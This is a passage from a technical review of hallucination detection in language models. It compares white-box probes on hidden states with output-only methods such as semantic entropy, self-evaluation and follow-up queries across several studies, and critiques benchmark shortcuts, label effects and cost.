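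The lead does not disappear on the largest model. On Llama-3.3-70B, a white-box detector came first on all seven datasets:

| Dataset | Best output-only | Best white-box |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage | 0.726 | 0.858 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.732 | 0.834 |
| HumanEval | 0.681 | 0.765 |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.803 | 0.835 |
| TriviaQA | 0.858 | 0.871 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 0.811 | 0.816 |
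| MBPP, short programs | 0.782 | 0.783 |

The difference on the last two is too small to matter. Llama-3.3-70B is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, whose weights are private, so these results may not apply to them.

### Why averages over a family mislead

Family averages are misleading for Llama-3.1-8B, much as they are for Llama-3.2-3B. On question answering, the eight white-box detectors average 0.700 and the four text-only detectors average 0.702, but SAPLMA, a white-box detector, scores 0.810, while the best text-only detector, SelfCheckGPT-NLI, scores 0.737.

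The white-box average combines two groups of detectors. PRISM, SAPLMA, the semantic entropy probe and MIND score between 0.78 and 0.82, while EigenScore, the ICR probe, HaloScope and contrast-consistent search score between 0.56 and 0.62. No white-box detector scores close to 0.70, so the average doesn't represent any of them. Adding another weak method to the benchmark would lower the average but not the best detector's score.

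All four of the stronger detectors train on labelled answers, an advantage that none of the output-only detectors has. One of the four is the semantic entropy probe. The original version of this probe learns to predict semantic entropy, but Li and colleagues' version learns to predict whether the answer is a hallucination, according to their implementation notes. That may explain why it scores 0.81 when semantic entropy itself scores only 0.625.

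Training on labels doesn't guarantee a high score, however. The ICR probe is also trained on them and scores 0.61, although Zhang and colleagues, who introduced it, found that it usually beat SAPLMA. Li and colleagues adapted several methods to fit a common pipeline, so a low score may be partly due to the adaptation.

Their scoring rule also makes weak detectors look better. It uses the test data to set the direction of each score, reversing the scale if higher scores go with correct answers, so none of the reported AUROCs is below 0.5. In practice, a user has to decide in advance whether a high score predicts failure. A detector that sometimes points the wrong way is therefore worse than its AUROC here suggests.

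### Errors about the world and errors about a supplied text

Averages also hide differences between kinds of hallucination. In the November 2025 study by Hajji and colleagues, which drew ten samples per question, semantic entropy was the best detector of errors about the world but missed most errors about a text in the prompt.

Questions based on Wikipedia and requests for details about nonexistent things tested the model's world knowledge. Three sets of passages tested for errors about a supplied text. Some passages lacked the answer, some contradicted common knowledge, and some contradicted themselves. The model was supposed to follow the passage even when the passage was false, and to recognize when the passage gave no usable answer.

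For Qwen-2.5-7B, the results on self-contradictory passages were:

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers | 0.469 |
| EigenScore | Hidden states of sampled answers | 0.469 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.504 |
| Average token entropy | Token probabilities | 0.510 |
| RAUQ | Attention to the preceding token, token probabilities | 0.709 |
| RAUQ, modified | Attention to the whole input, token probabilities | 0.722 |

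EigenScore, which also relies on differences between samples, did no better than semantic entropy. Access to internals helped only when the detector used attention.

RAUQ's lead of 0.21 over the best output-only detector is one of the few white-box gains that doesn't depend on training with labelled answers. Hajji and colleagues used the test benchmarks to choose how much weight RAUQ gives to attention, which favours their method, but choosing from only nine settings probably doesn't account for a lead that large.

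The advantage is much smaller when all the datasets are combined, with the best attention method leading the best output-only detector by less than 0.04 on every model. A detector can also score higher on the combined data by telling the datasets apart. For example, Mistral-7B's attention scores suggested more uncertainty about unanswerable questions than about answerable ones from other datasets, but the difference was less clear when both kinds of question came from the same dataset.

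The study omits self-evaluation, an output-only method that asks the model about its own answer and does well on questions about a supplied text. On SQuAD v2, where some questions have no answer in the passage, self-evaluation was the best output-only detector on all five models that Li and colleagues tested, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82. The best white-box detector still scored 0.06 to 0.13 higher. Internal access therefore seems to help detect errors about a source, but comparing white-box detectors only with sampling exaggerates the gain.

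### Invented entities in long answers

The comparisons so far give each answer a single score. In September 2025, Obeso and colleagues tested whether detectors could find individual errors in long answers, such as an invented name, date or citation. They asked models for as many specific details as possible on topics including medicine, court cases and the lives of well-known people.

Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the answers by picking out each entity, searching the web for evidence, and marking the entity as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two counted as hallucinations. Every token in an entity received that entity's label.

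The labels are fairly noisy, so even an ideal detector would lose points on this test. A human annotator agreed with 42 of 50 labels. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages, and the labeling procedure caught 81% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities it checked.

The linear probe reads the hidden state of each token at a layer near the end of the model. If it assigns token *i* a probability *p*ᵢ of belonging to a hallucination, the score for the whole entity *s* is the highest of these:

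score(*s*) = max *p*ᵢ, over the tokens *i* in *s*

As with token probabilities, taking the maximum score keeps correct tokens from hiding a wrong one. The probe first learns to label every token, then training gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each entity.

A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's weights to make hallucinations easier to detect. Using it requires permission to modify the model as well as read it.

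For semantic entropy, the researchers cut the answer off just before each entity, sampled ten continuations and grouped them by meaning. The AUROCs were:

| Model and test | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, long factual answers | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long medical answers | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
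| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, long factual answers | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, long medical answers | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, TriviaQA | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

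On long answers, the linear probe beat the best output-only score by 0.09 to 0.23. One likely reason is that a long answer can continue in many correct ways. A biography could next mention a person's school, first job or spouse, so the samples differ even when the model knows all three facts. On short trivia questions, which have fewer correct continuations, the linear probe came second to token entropy for the smaller model.

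The TriviaQA test is easier than ordinary use because it includes only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five, which removes many borderline cases.

The mathematics results show how much an output-only detector's performance depends on its implementation. Obeso and colleagues extracted the final answer from each sample before comparing meanings, and semantic entropy reached 0.852 on Llama-3.1-8B, slightly above the linear probe. OpenHalDet compares full responses, and semantic entropy scored 0.515 for the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The datasets differ, but two worked solutions can easily reach the same answer without implying each other.

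Obeso and colleagues also asked the models whether particular sentences in their answers contained a hallucination. This self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. They then fine-tuned the models for this task on labelled examples, which helped only slightly, so labels alone don't explain the probes' advantage over self-evaluation. A separate judge that read the text without searching the web might have done better, but they didn't test one.

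Even the best probe is too error-prone for many uses. With thresholds set to wrongly flag 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probe detected 72% of hallucinated entities in Llama-3.3-70B's long factual answers, the linear probe 65%, and semantic entropy 39%.

In another test, Llama-3.3-70B answered short factual questions and stopped whenever a LoRA probe's score passed a threshold. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 28% to 50%, but it attempted only 19% of questions, down from 76%. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, and correct answers fell from 21 to 10.

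Unlike the linear probe, the LoRA probe modifies the model, which can also make the model worse. Without a penalty for changing the model's behaviour, the LoRA probe reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 70.9% to 63.4%. With a suitable penalty, the score was 71.2% and the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

### What each detector costs

Li and colleagues measured the detectors' running times with Llama-3.2-3B on one GPU and averaged them over four datasets. The times cover up to 100 examples and include collecting the evidence a detector needs, training the detector if necessary, and scoring.

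| Detector | Extra tokens generated per answer | Seconds per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 |
| PRISM | 0 | 4.8 |
| Verbalized confidence | 3 | 10.9 |
| ICR probe | 0 | 13.0 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0 | 18.7 |
| MIND | 0 | 84.3 |
| Self-evaluation | 68 | 173.9 |
| EigenScore | 224 | 433.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 224 | 441.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 224 | 443.8 |

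SAPLMA takes about one hundredth as long as the sampling methods because it reuses the original answer. Perplexity also reuses it, so internal access saves no time over the simplest probability score. Self-evaluation is slow here because the model writes a short assessment before its verdict, which it does not do in the basic form of P(True). The benchmark lists SAR at 5.1 seconds, which probably excludes the time needed to generate its five samples.

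The times don't include labelling answers for training. The AUROCs listed beside them suggest that this omission matters, though they appear to come from the same small runs, with about 60 training examples and 20 test examples per dataset. In those runs, SAPLMA averaged 0.58 and perplexity 0.77. In the main results for the same four datasets, SAPLMA averaged 0.72 and perplexity 0.67. When few labels are available, perplexity, which needs none for training, may also be more accurate than SAPLMA.

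Detection requires even more computation when agents take many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that stated confidence and probes need about as much computation as a single run, while resampling needs more with each step. Detector accuracy is also harder to measure because an agent can make a mistake early and correct it later. The tool-call test in OpenHalDet covers only one action, so it does not capture such corrections. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) tests uncertainty scores on τ²-bench, where agents talk to simulated users. The benchmark has no labels for individual turns, so the scores have to be compared with the success of the whole task. A detector that correctly flags an early mistake would therefore lose points if the agent recovered and completed the task.

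## Controls for shortcuts and unequal training

White-box detectors may lead in these benchmarks for reasons other than internal access. A probe may respond to wording that gives the label away, which a program could detect from the text alone. A text-only control can test for this. A supervised probe may also lead because it was trained on labels, which most of the output-only detectors so far did not use. Training an output-only detector on the same labels can test for that advantage.

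*PARALLAX*, a preprint from May 2026, focuses on the first problem. It tests 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and four of them on eleven more models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. It concludes that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from how researchers built the benchmarks. Some of its evidence supports this conclusion, but several of its results contradict each other.

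### Answers that come with the dataset

According to the paper, four of the datasets put both a right and a wrong answer in the prompt. These are HaluEval, TruthfulQA, MedHallu (medical questions) and a set of questions about legal cases. The paper's control compares the words of two answers, giving rare words more weight:

similarity = cos(*v*(hallucinated answer), *v*(reference answer))

The score is computed from *v*, the list of weighted word counts for an answer. It uses no language model, yet its AUROC is 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The paper argues that a probe with a similar AUROC may be detecting only differences in wording.

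As printed, however, the formula gives both answers to a question the same score, so it can't distinguish them. The 0.98 probably comes from comparing each scored answer with the reference answer, which a detector doesn't have in practice. A classifier trained on the text of the answers would have been a better test for shortcuts.

A second check replaces the supplied answers with ones the model has just generated. It uses DRIFT, a probe that the paper introduces, which averages the hidden states over the answer at each of four layers in the upper part of the model, takes the difference between each pair of averages, and fits a logistic regression to the differences. For Llama-3.3-70B, the regression has 49,164 inputs per answer. On HaluEval, DRIFT's AUROC was 0.96 with supplied answers and 0.62 with generated ones.

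The paper attributes most of this drop to the supplied answers, but its transfer experiment casts doubt on the size of the effect. In that experiment, the researchers trained DRIFT on one dataset and tested it on another:

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | **0.640** | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.489 | **0.401** | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
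| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | **0.595** | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | **0.437** | 0.307 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | **0.804** |

When DRIFT was trained and tested on HaluEval's supplied answers, it scored 0.640 here, almost the same as its 0.62 on fresh answers. The paper doesn't explain why this is so far below 0.96, and its table of verified results gives a third figure for the same test, 0.91. Some of the drop from 0.96 to 0.62 may therefore come from a change in the experiment other than the source of the answers. A higher score on fresh answers is also possible, since the best white-box detector in the benchmark by Li and colleagues reached 0.835 with the same model on HaluEval questions.

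Most of the transfer scores are close to 0.5. A few are far below it, which means the probe tended to rank wrong answers as safer than right ones. The paper says that probes transfer well between datasets of the same type, and cites the score of 0.725 from HaluEval to HaluBench. But it classes those datasets as different types, HaluEval as supplied text and HaluBench as freely generated text. Transfer from RAGTruth to HaluBench, the two datasets it classes as freely generated, has the lowest score in the table, 0.307.

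Overlap between HaluEval and HaluBench is a simpler explanation for the 0.725. *Token-Guard* (2026), which takes its test data from HaluBench, lists HaluEval as one of HaluBench's components.

### How much comes from the labels

The main positive result in *PARALLAX* is on HaluBench, where DRIFT and SAPLMA reach 0.91 and SelfCheckGPT 0.54. Both probes train on labelled answers, and SelfCheckGPT doesn't. The paper also includes a detector that fits a logistic regression to statistics of the token log-probabilities, such as their average, minimum and slope. Comparing it with the plain average log-probability gives a rough estimate of what training contributes:

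| Dataset | Average log-probability, untrained | Log-probability statistics, trained | SAPLMA, trained on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

SAPLMA beats the untrained score by 0.35 on HaluBench and 0.24 on TruthfulQA. The trained output-only detector beats the same score by 0.20 and 0.11, though some of that improvement comes from using more statistics rather than from the labels. SAPLMA's lead over the trained output-only detector, 0.15 on HaluBench and 0.13 on TruthfulQA, is a better estimate of what hidden states add than its lead over SelfCheckGPT.

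Even the 0.15 may include textual shortcuts. On HaluBench, the text-similarity score is 0.77, slightly above the trained log-probability detector. The paper's best single detector there did about as well with 20 labelled answers as with the full training set. This could be because the model represents hallucination very clearly, or because some obvious feature of the text separates the two classes.

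SAPLMA's lead over SelfCheckGPT holds across models. Averaged over the twelve models, SAPLMA scored 0.88 on HaluBench and 0.71 on TruthfulQA, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.56 and 0.54. Model size made little difference on HaluBench, where SAPLMA scored 0.89 with the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B.

DRIFT's distinctive use of differences between layers doesn't seem to matter. A version that instead joined the hidden states from different layers averaged 0.88 on HaluBench and 0.72 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.88 and 0.67 for DRIFT.

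### Who wrote the answers

Whether these results apply to a model's own errors depends on whether that model wrote the answers. *PARALLAX* describes RAGTruth and HaluBench as datasets in which the model responds freely, but the probes probably read the hidden states of a different model from the one that responded.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The models answered questions from retrieved passages, described businesses from structured data, and summarized news. Two people independently marked the unsupported parts of each answer, and agreed on whether there were any in 91.8% of cases.

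None of those six models is among the twelve in *PARALLAX*. The paper attributes its RAGTruth labels to expert annotation and mentions no new annotation, so it almost certainly scored the existing answers.

The twelve models probably did not write their own HaluBench answers either, though this is less certain. *Token-Guard* lists HaluBench's components as HaluEval, RAGTruth and existing question sets on finance, medicine, COVID-19 and reading comprehension. The HaluEval part contains answers from ChatGPT. *PARALLAX* reports 250 correct and 250 hallucinated HaluBench answers without distinguishing between models, and these counts would probably have differed between models if each had written its own answers.

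Sampling detectors are at a disadvantage when they score text that another model wrote. Semantic entropy gives the same score to all six RAGTruth answers to a prompt, regardless of which are wrong. SelfCheckGPT compares the scored answer with new samples, but here the samples come from Llama-3.3-70B and the answer might come from Llama-2-7B. Two accurate summaries of an article can include different details, and SelfCheckGPT may treat the difference as a sign of error. Log-probabilities measure how unlikely the text is under Llama-3.3-70B, not the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

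The probes' score of 0.91 is therefore closer to a fact-checking result. The paper didn't test the natural alternative for that task, a capable judge that reads the source and the answer. The closest detector it tested was P(True), which scored 0.60 on HaluBench without training.

### Conflicting results on RAGTruth

In the results table of *PARALLAX*, PRISM scores 0.39 on RAGTruth and a detector called activation variance scores 0.78. Yet *PARALLAX* states that all 22 detectors score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and presents the dataset as an unsolved problem for detectors that use internals. Activation variance measures how much hidden states differ across ten sampled answers and trains a logistic regression on the differences. If the 0.78 is correct, internal access gives a large advantage on RAGTruth, where no output-only detector exceeds 0.55. *PARALLAX* doesn't discuss this score.

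The text-similarity results are also inconsistent. The paper reports a score of about 0.50 on freely generated answers, but the table gives 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth.

The RAGTruth results also conflict with those of Li and colleagues:

| Detector on RAGTruth | Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | *PARALLAX*, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| P(True) or self-evaluation | 0.73 | 0.55 |
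| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity or average log-probability | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| MIND | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The choice of model is unlikely to explain the 0.32 difference in SAPLMA's scores, since SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on all four models that Li and colleagues tested on RAGTruth. They also averaged hidden states over the answer, while the SAPLMA version in *PARALLAX* uses only the last token, which could miss an error in the middle of a long answer. But DRIFT also averages over the answer, and it scored only 0.47.

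Output-only detectors also score lower in *PARALLAX*, so the main cause is probably something that affects every detector, such as the answers or their labels. Li and colleagues scored each model's own answers, which could let a detector use the model's uncertainty, and labelled them against references. Niu and colleagues' annotators instead compared answers with the source text and marked any unsupported claim as a hallucination, even if it was true. A model's confidence in a claim, even a true one, therefore doesn't show that the source supports it. Because the two studies differ in both who wrote the answers and how they were labelled, comparing their results can't separate the two effects. That would take an experiment that applies the same labelling rules to a model's own answers and to answers it didn't write.

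It is odd that trained probes did no better than chance in *PARALLAX*. Niu and colleagues found hallucinations in about 14% of the answers from each OpenAI model and 66% of those from Mistral-7B. A probe that learned only to recognize each model's style should therefore beat chance, unless the 500 answers in *PARALLAX* came mostly from models with similar error rates. The *PARALLAX* split leaves only about 100 answers for testing, so a detector that guesses could easily score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62. That range includes SAPLMA's 0.46 but not the 0.78 for activation variance.

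The low scores also do not mean that the text contains too little evidence. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on their labels, and it detected hallucinations about as well as existing methods that prompt GPT-4.

### Training on follow-up questions

An output-only detector can also train on the model's answers to further questions. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, call their version QueRE. After the model answers, the detector asks about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model thinks its answer is correct and whether it can explain it. GPT-4 wrote 40 of them. For each question *q*ⱼ, the detector records:

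*z*ⱼ = P(yes | question, answer, *q*ⱼ)

The method rescales the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to one, and includes the model's confidence before and after it sees its own answer. For questions with fixed options, it includes the probability of each option. A linear classifier then learns from labelled answers which patterns predict an error. No single reply has to be honest or well calibrated, because the classifier can learn to give it little weight or to reverse it.

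The comparison below uses Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The hidden-state probe is a linear classifier that reads the last token and also trains on labels. Each cell gives the range of AUROCs over the three models:

| Task | Confidence after answering | Hidden-state probe | QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, open factual questions | 0.80–0.85 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.95–0.96 |
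| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 0.78–0.92 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.89–0.96 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 0.66–0.76 | 0.70–0.87 | 0.70–0.90 |
| HaluEval | 0.50–0.57 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.60–0.75 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.55–0.61 | 0.84–0.95 | 0.72–0.96 |
| WinoGrande, ambiguous pronouns | 0.52–0.53 | 0.54–0.59 | 0.53–0.54 |
| DHate, hate speech | 0.45–0.66 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.79–0.86 |

QueRE had the higher AUROC in 12 of the 21 combinations of task and model. It scored higher in every comparison on Natural Questions, SQuAD and HaluEval, and lower in every comparison on WinoGrande and DHate. When both detectors could train on labels, the white-box detector no longer had a general advantage.

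The hidden-state probe was probably not strong, though. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, it scored below a single confidence question for every model. On SQuAD v2, by contrast, Li and colleagues' best white-box detector beat self-evaluation on every model. When Sam and colleagues replaced the linear classifiers with small neural networks, QueRE still led on both datasets. But some of the networks that used hidden states scored exactly 0.5, which suggests that their training had failed.

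The labels may also have raised detectors' scores. On SQuAD, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a right answer with extra words is labeled wrong. A detector could score higher by recognizing long answers instead of false ones.

QueRE's advantage over sampling was smaller on commercial models. On Natural Questions, it scored 0.68 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, below semantic entropy for GPT-3.5 (0.71) and agreement among ten samples for GPT-4o-mini (0.70). On GSM8K, QueRE beat the best alternative by 0.03 for GPT-3.5 and by 0.18 for GPT-4o-mini.

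The follow-up questions take extra computation but can run in parallel. For Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, the full set took 0.89 seconds per answer, compared with 2.44 for semantic entropy. If an interface doesn't return probabilities, the detector can run each question several times and count the replies. In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02.

Sam and colleagues also replaced the questions with unrelated sentences. The features still predicted errors, though generally less well, so QueRE doesn't depend entirely on the model's ability to judge itself. Each prompt makes the model process its earlier answer again, and the probability of "yes" summarizes the result in one number. This gives the detector some of the information in the hidden states through an ordinary interface, and its classifier fits only about 50 numbers instead of thousands.

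### Training a reader on the same text

Another control is to train a language model on the same text and labels as the probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* does this for Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times per token. The task is a set of synthetic logic questions, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to classify as true, false or unknown.

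In an earlier version of the test, the probe read everything before the line containing the final answer. In an audit of 1,557 answers, 56% had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. The revised test gives the probe only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and excludes responses in which a text filter finds an answer within those 48 tokens.

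| Detector | First set of questions | First set, relabelled | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.523 | 0.530 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, text only | 0.552 | 0.617 | 0.651 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, text only | 0.770 | 0.523 | 0.701 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | 0.777 | 0.683 |

The model sometimes keeps writing after it gives an answer. The original labels use its last answer, while the relabelled results and the second set use its first. A simpler text classifier, based on counts of words and character sequences, scored 0.641 on the first set with the original labels.

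The probe clearly beat token probabilities on both sets. It didn't clearly beat DeBERTa, a small language model that reads only the text, except on the relabelled first set. That result is weak evidence because the relabelled test contained only 29 wrong answers, and DeBERTa's score fell by 0.25 when about 4% of the labels changed. On the larger second set, the probe and DeBERTa had similar scores. If the study had used only Qwen as its text reader, hidden states would have appeared to contain much more information than the text.

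Question difficulty explains part of the probe's success. On the second set, token probabilities and simple features of the question, such as its length and the number of rules, gave an AUROC of 0.681. These features also included the correct option, which a detector wouldn't know in practice. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the increase ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

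In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 72% for DeBERTa and 75% for the word-count classifier. In most pairs, the wrong response reached its final answer sooner. Across all 237 pairs in the second set, the probe ranked the right response higher in 76% of the pairs where the wrong one reached its final answer sooner and 52% of the rest. The probe may therefore have been detecting that the model was about to answer quickly, which DeBERTa and the word-count classifier could also detect from the first 48 tokens.

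The study also tested whether the early probe helps decide which answers to accept once the model has finished four answers to each question. The output-only baseline used the answers' agreement, length and token probabilities, as well as features of the question. Adding the probe to this baseline produced no measurable improvement on either the second set of logic questions or GSM8K. The probe's remaining advantage is that it can give a warning after 48 tokens, before any answer is complete.

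## Experiments that predict one model's errors from another model's internals

A text-only control can fail because its classifier is weak, even when the text contains everything a detector needs. A stronger control uses a second, capable model. Suppose a probe on model A's hidden states predicts which questions A will get wrong. Someone without access to A's weights can run an open-weight model B on the same questions and train a probe on B's hidden states to predict A's errors. This requires A's answers and a way to mark them, but no access to A's internals, so the probe on B is an output-only detector with respect to A. If it does as well as the probe on A, then access to A's weights gave no advantage.

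Ashuach and colleagues call the difference between the two probes the premium gap:

premium gap = AUROC(probe on A) − AUROC(best probe on another model)

A positive gap suggests that A's hidden states contain information about its errors that is private to A.

### What the question alone gives away

The model used to predict another model's errors can be very small. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too few to store much factual knowledge. A classifier given only the encoder's representation of each question predicted Llama-3-8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets, without using Llama's internals or answers.

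Seo and colleagues describe three shortcuts that let a classifier predict one model's errors from another model's internals. First, some answer keys are incomplete. One dataset lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as errors, and a classifier can learn which topics have this problem. Second, models are stronger in some domains than others, so a classifier can do well by flagging every question from a weak domain. Third, a model that guesses on a question with two options is right about half the time, so a question's format also predicts errors.

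To limit these shortcuts, they removed two-option questions from some datasets and tested on domains absent from the training data. The table compares the encoder with a neural-network probe on Llama-3-8B. The last column is an output-only score that averages the highest token probabilities at the start of the answer when the prompt asks for one word.

| Dataset | Question encoder | Probe on Llama | One-word confidence |
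|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.731 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.721 |
| Mintaka, no two-option questions, new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| Explain (long answers), original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.629 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.623 |

On ParaRel, most of the probe's original score could be obtained from the question. With the controls, one-word confidence scored about 0.03 higher than the probe on both ParaRel and Mintaka, but the probe still scored higher on long answers.

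Seo and colleagues treat the probe's lead over the encoder as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. The lead probably overstates that awareness, because a large model can estimate how obscure a question is far better than a tiny encoder can, and this ability isn't specific to the model that answers.

### Probes on models of similar size

Ashuach and colleagues used stronger outsiders. In their main experiments, probes predict the errors of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in turn. For each model, the outsiders are the other two models and an embedding model of similar size, which represents text but doesn't answer questions. Three datasets test factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA, and HotpotQA without its supporting documents) and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

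The probes read the hidden state of the question's last token, before the model has written any of its answer. The researchers trained a logistic regression at every fifth layer and averaged the AUROCs over the layers. In the table, each cell gives the premium gap for Gemma, Llama and Qwen in that order:

| Dataset | Agreement on correctness | Gap on all questions | Gap where models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
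| Mintaka | 77% | +0.017, +0.002, −0.005 | +0.023, +0.032, +0.016 |
| TriviaQA | 80% | +0.018, 0.000, −0.010 | +0.034, +0.018, +0.015 |
| HotpotQA | 83% | +0.021, −0.012, −0.007 | +0.025, +0.020, +0.015 |
| MATH | 72% | −0.006, −0.005, 0.000 | −0.010, −0.011, −0.004 |
| GSM1K | 82% | −0.025, −0.014, −0.011 | −0.035, +0.012, −0.060 |

On the full test sets, only Gemma's errors were easier to predict from its own hidden states than from another model's, and only for factual questions. Gemma's hidden states also tended to be the best at predicting the other models' errors, so its advantage may reflect better representations in general. Using each probe's best layer instead of the average didn't produce a reliable gap for Llama or Qwen.

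The Mintaka results show that a probe's lead depends heavily on which outside model it is compared with. In the study by Seo and colleagues, the probe on Llama-3-8B beat the small encoder by 0.10 on the original dataset. Here, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B beat the best outside model by 0.002. The two studies also used different probes, but most of the 0.10 lead seems to be due to the encoder being weak.

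### Questions on which the models disagree

Even if model A has private information about its own errors, probes on A and on model B could predict those errors about equally well on a full test set. The two models are both right or both wrong on roughly 75–80% of questions, so a sign inside B that B will succeed is also a fairly good sign that A will. The probe on B could be using B's private information as a substitute for A's.

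To remove this substitute, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The gap was then positive and statistically significant for all three models on all three factual datasets. It did not appear consistently in mathematics.

The paper summarizes the factual gap as about 5%, which is a share of the room for improvement and not a difference in AUROC:

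share of gap closed = (probe on A − best other probe) / (1 − best other probe)

The probe's lead over the best other probe ranges from 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across the nine comparisons. The 0.034 lead, for Gemma on TriviaQA, is 6.8% of the difference between the best other probe's score and a perfect score.

The researchers did not retrain the probes on the disagreement questions, because a probe on B could then have predicted A's correctness without any information from inside A. Suppose a probe on B predicts perfectly whether B will be right. If the models agree on 80% of questions, its predictions are also correct for A 80% of the time. On the disagreement questions, they are always wrong for A, since A is right exactly when B is wrong. Retraining the probe on those questions could reverse its predictions and make them all correct.

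Leaving the probes unchanged creates a different bias. What the outsider's probe learned about B's own success now makes its predictions worse, so the gap combines the benefit of A's private signal with the harm from B's. This can only happen if some private information exists, which supports the paper's main claim, but the gap may overstate how much A's hidden states contribute.

The reported gaps and percentages imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on the full factual datasets but only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the disagreement questions. These probes therefore mostly detect difficulty that the models share. An auditor also can't restrict a detector to the disagreement questions, because identifying them requires knowing which answers are correct. For ordinary use, the gap on the full test set is the better estimate of how much access to a model's internals helps.

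The factual gap was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive from about layers 10 to 15 onward. At the best layers, it ranged from 0.030 to 0.081 across the three main models. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that later layers reflect whether this model has retrieved the fact, which depends on its own training. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem's structure, which any capable model can represent.

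The evidence for mathematics is stronger on MATH, which has at least 2,500 disagreement questions for each pair of models, than on GSM1K, which has 142 to 216. Adding the larger Qwen-3-32B as an outsider made the GSM1K gaps for the three smaller models more negative, between −0.09 and −0.17. With Qwen-3-32B as the model under test, the layer-averaged gap on factual disagreements was 0.022 on TriviaQA, 0.015 on HotpotQA and zero on Mintaka. These results show no sign that private information grows with model size, although one larger model isn't enough to settle that.

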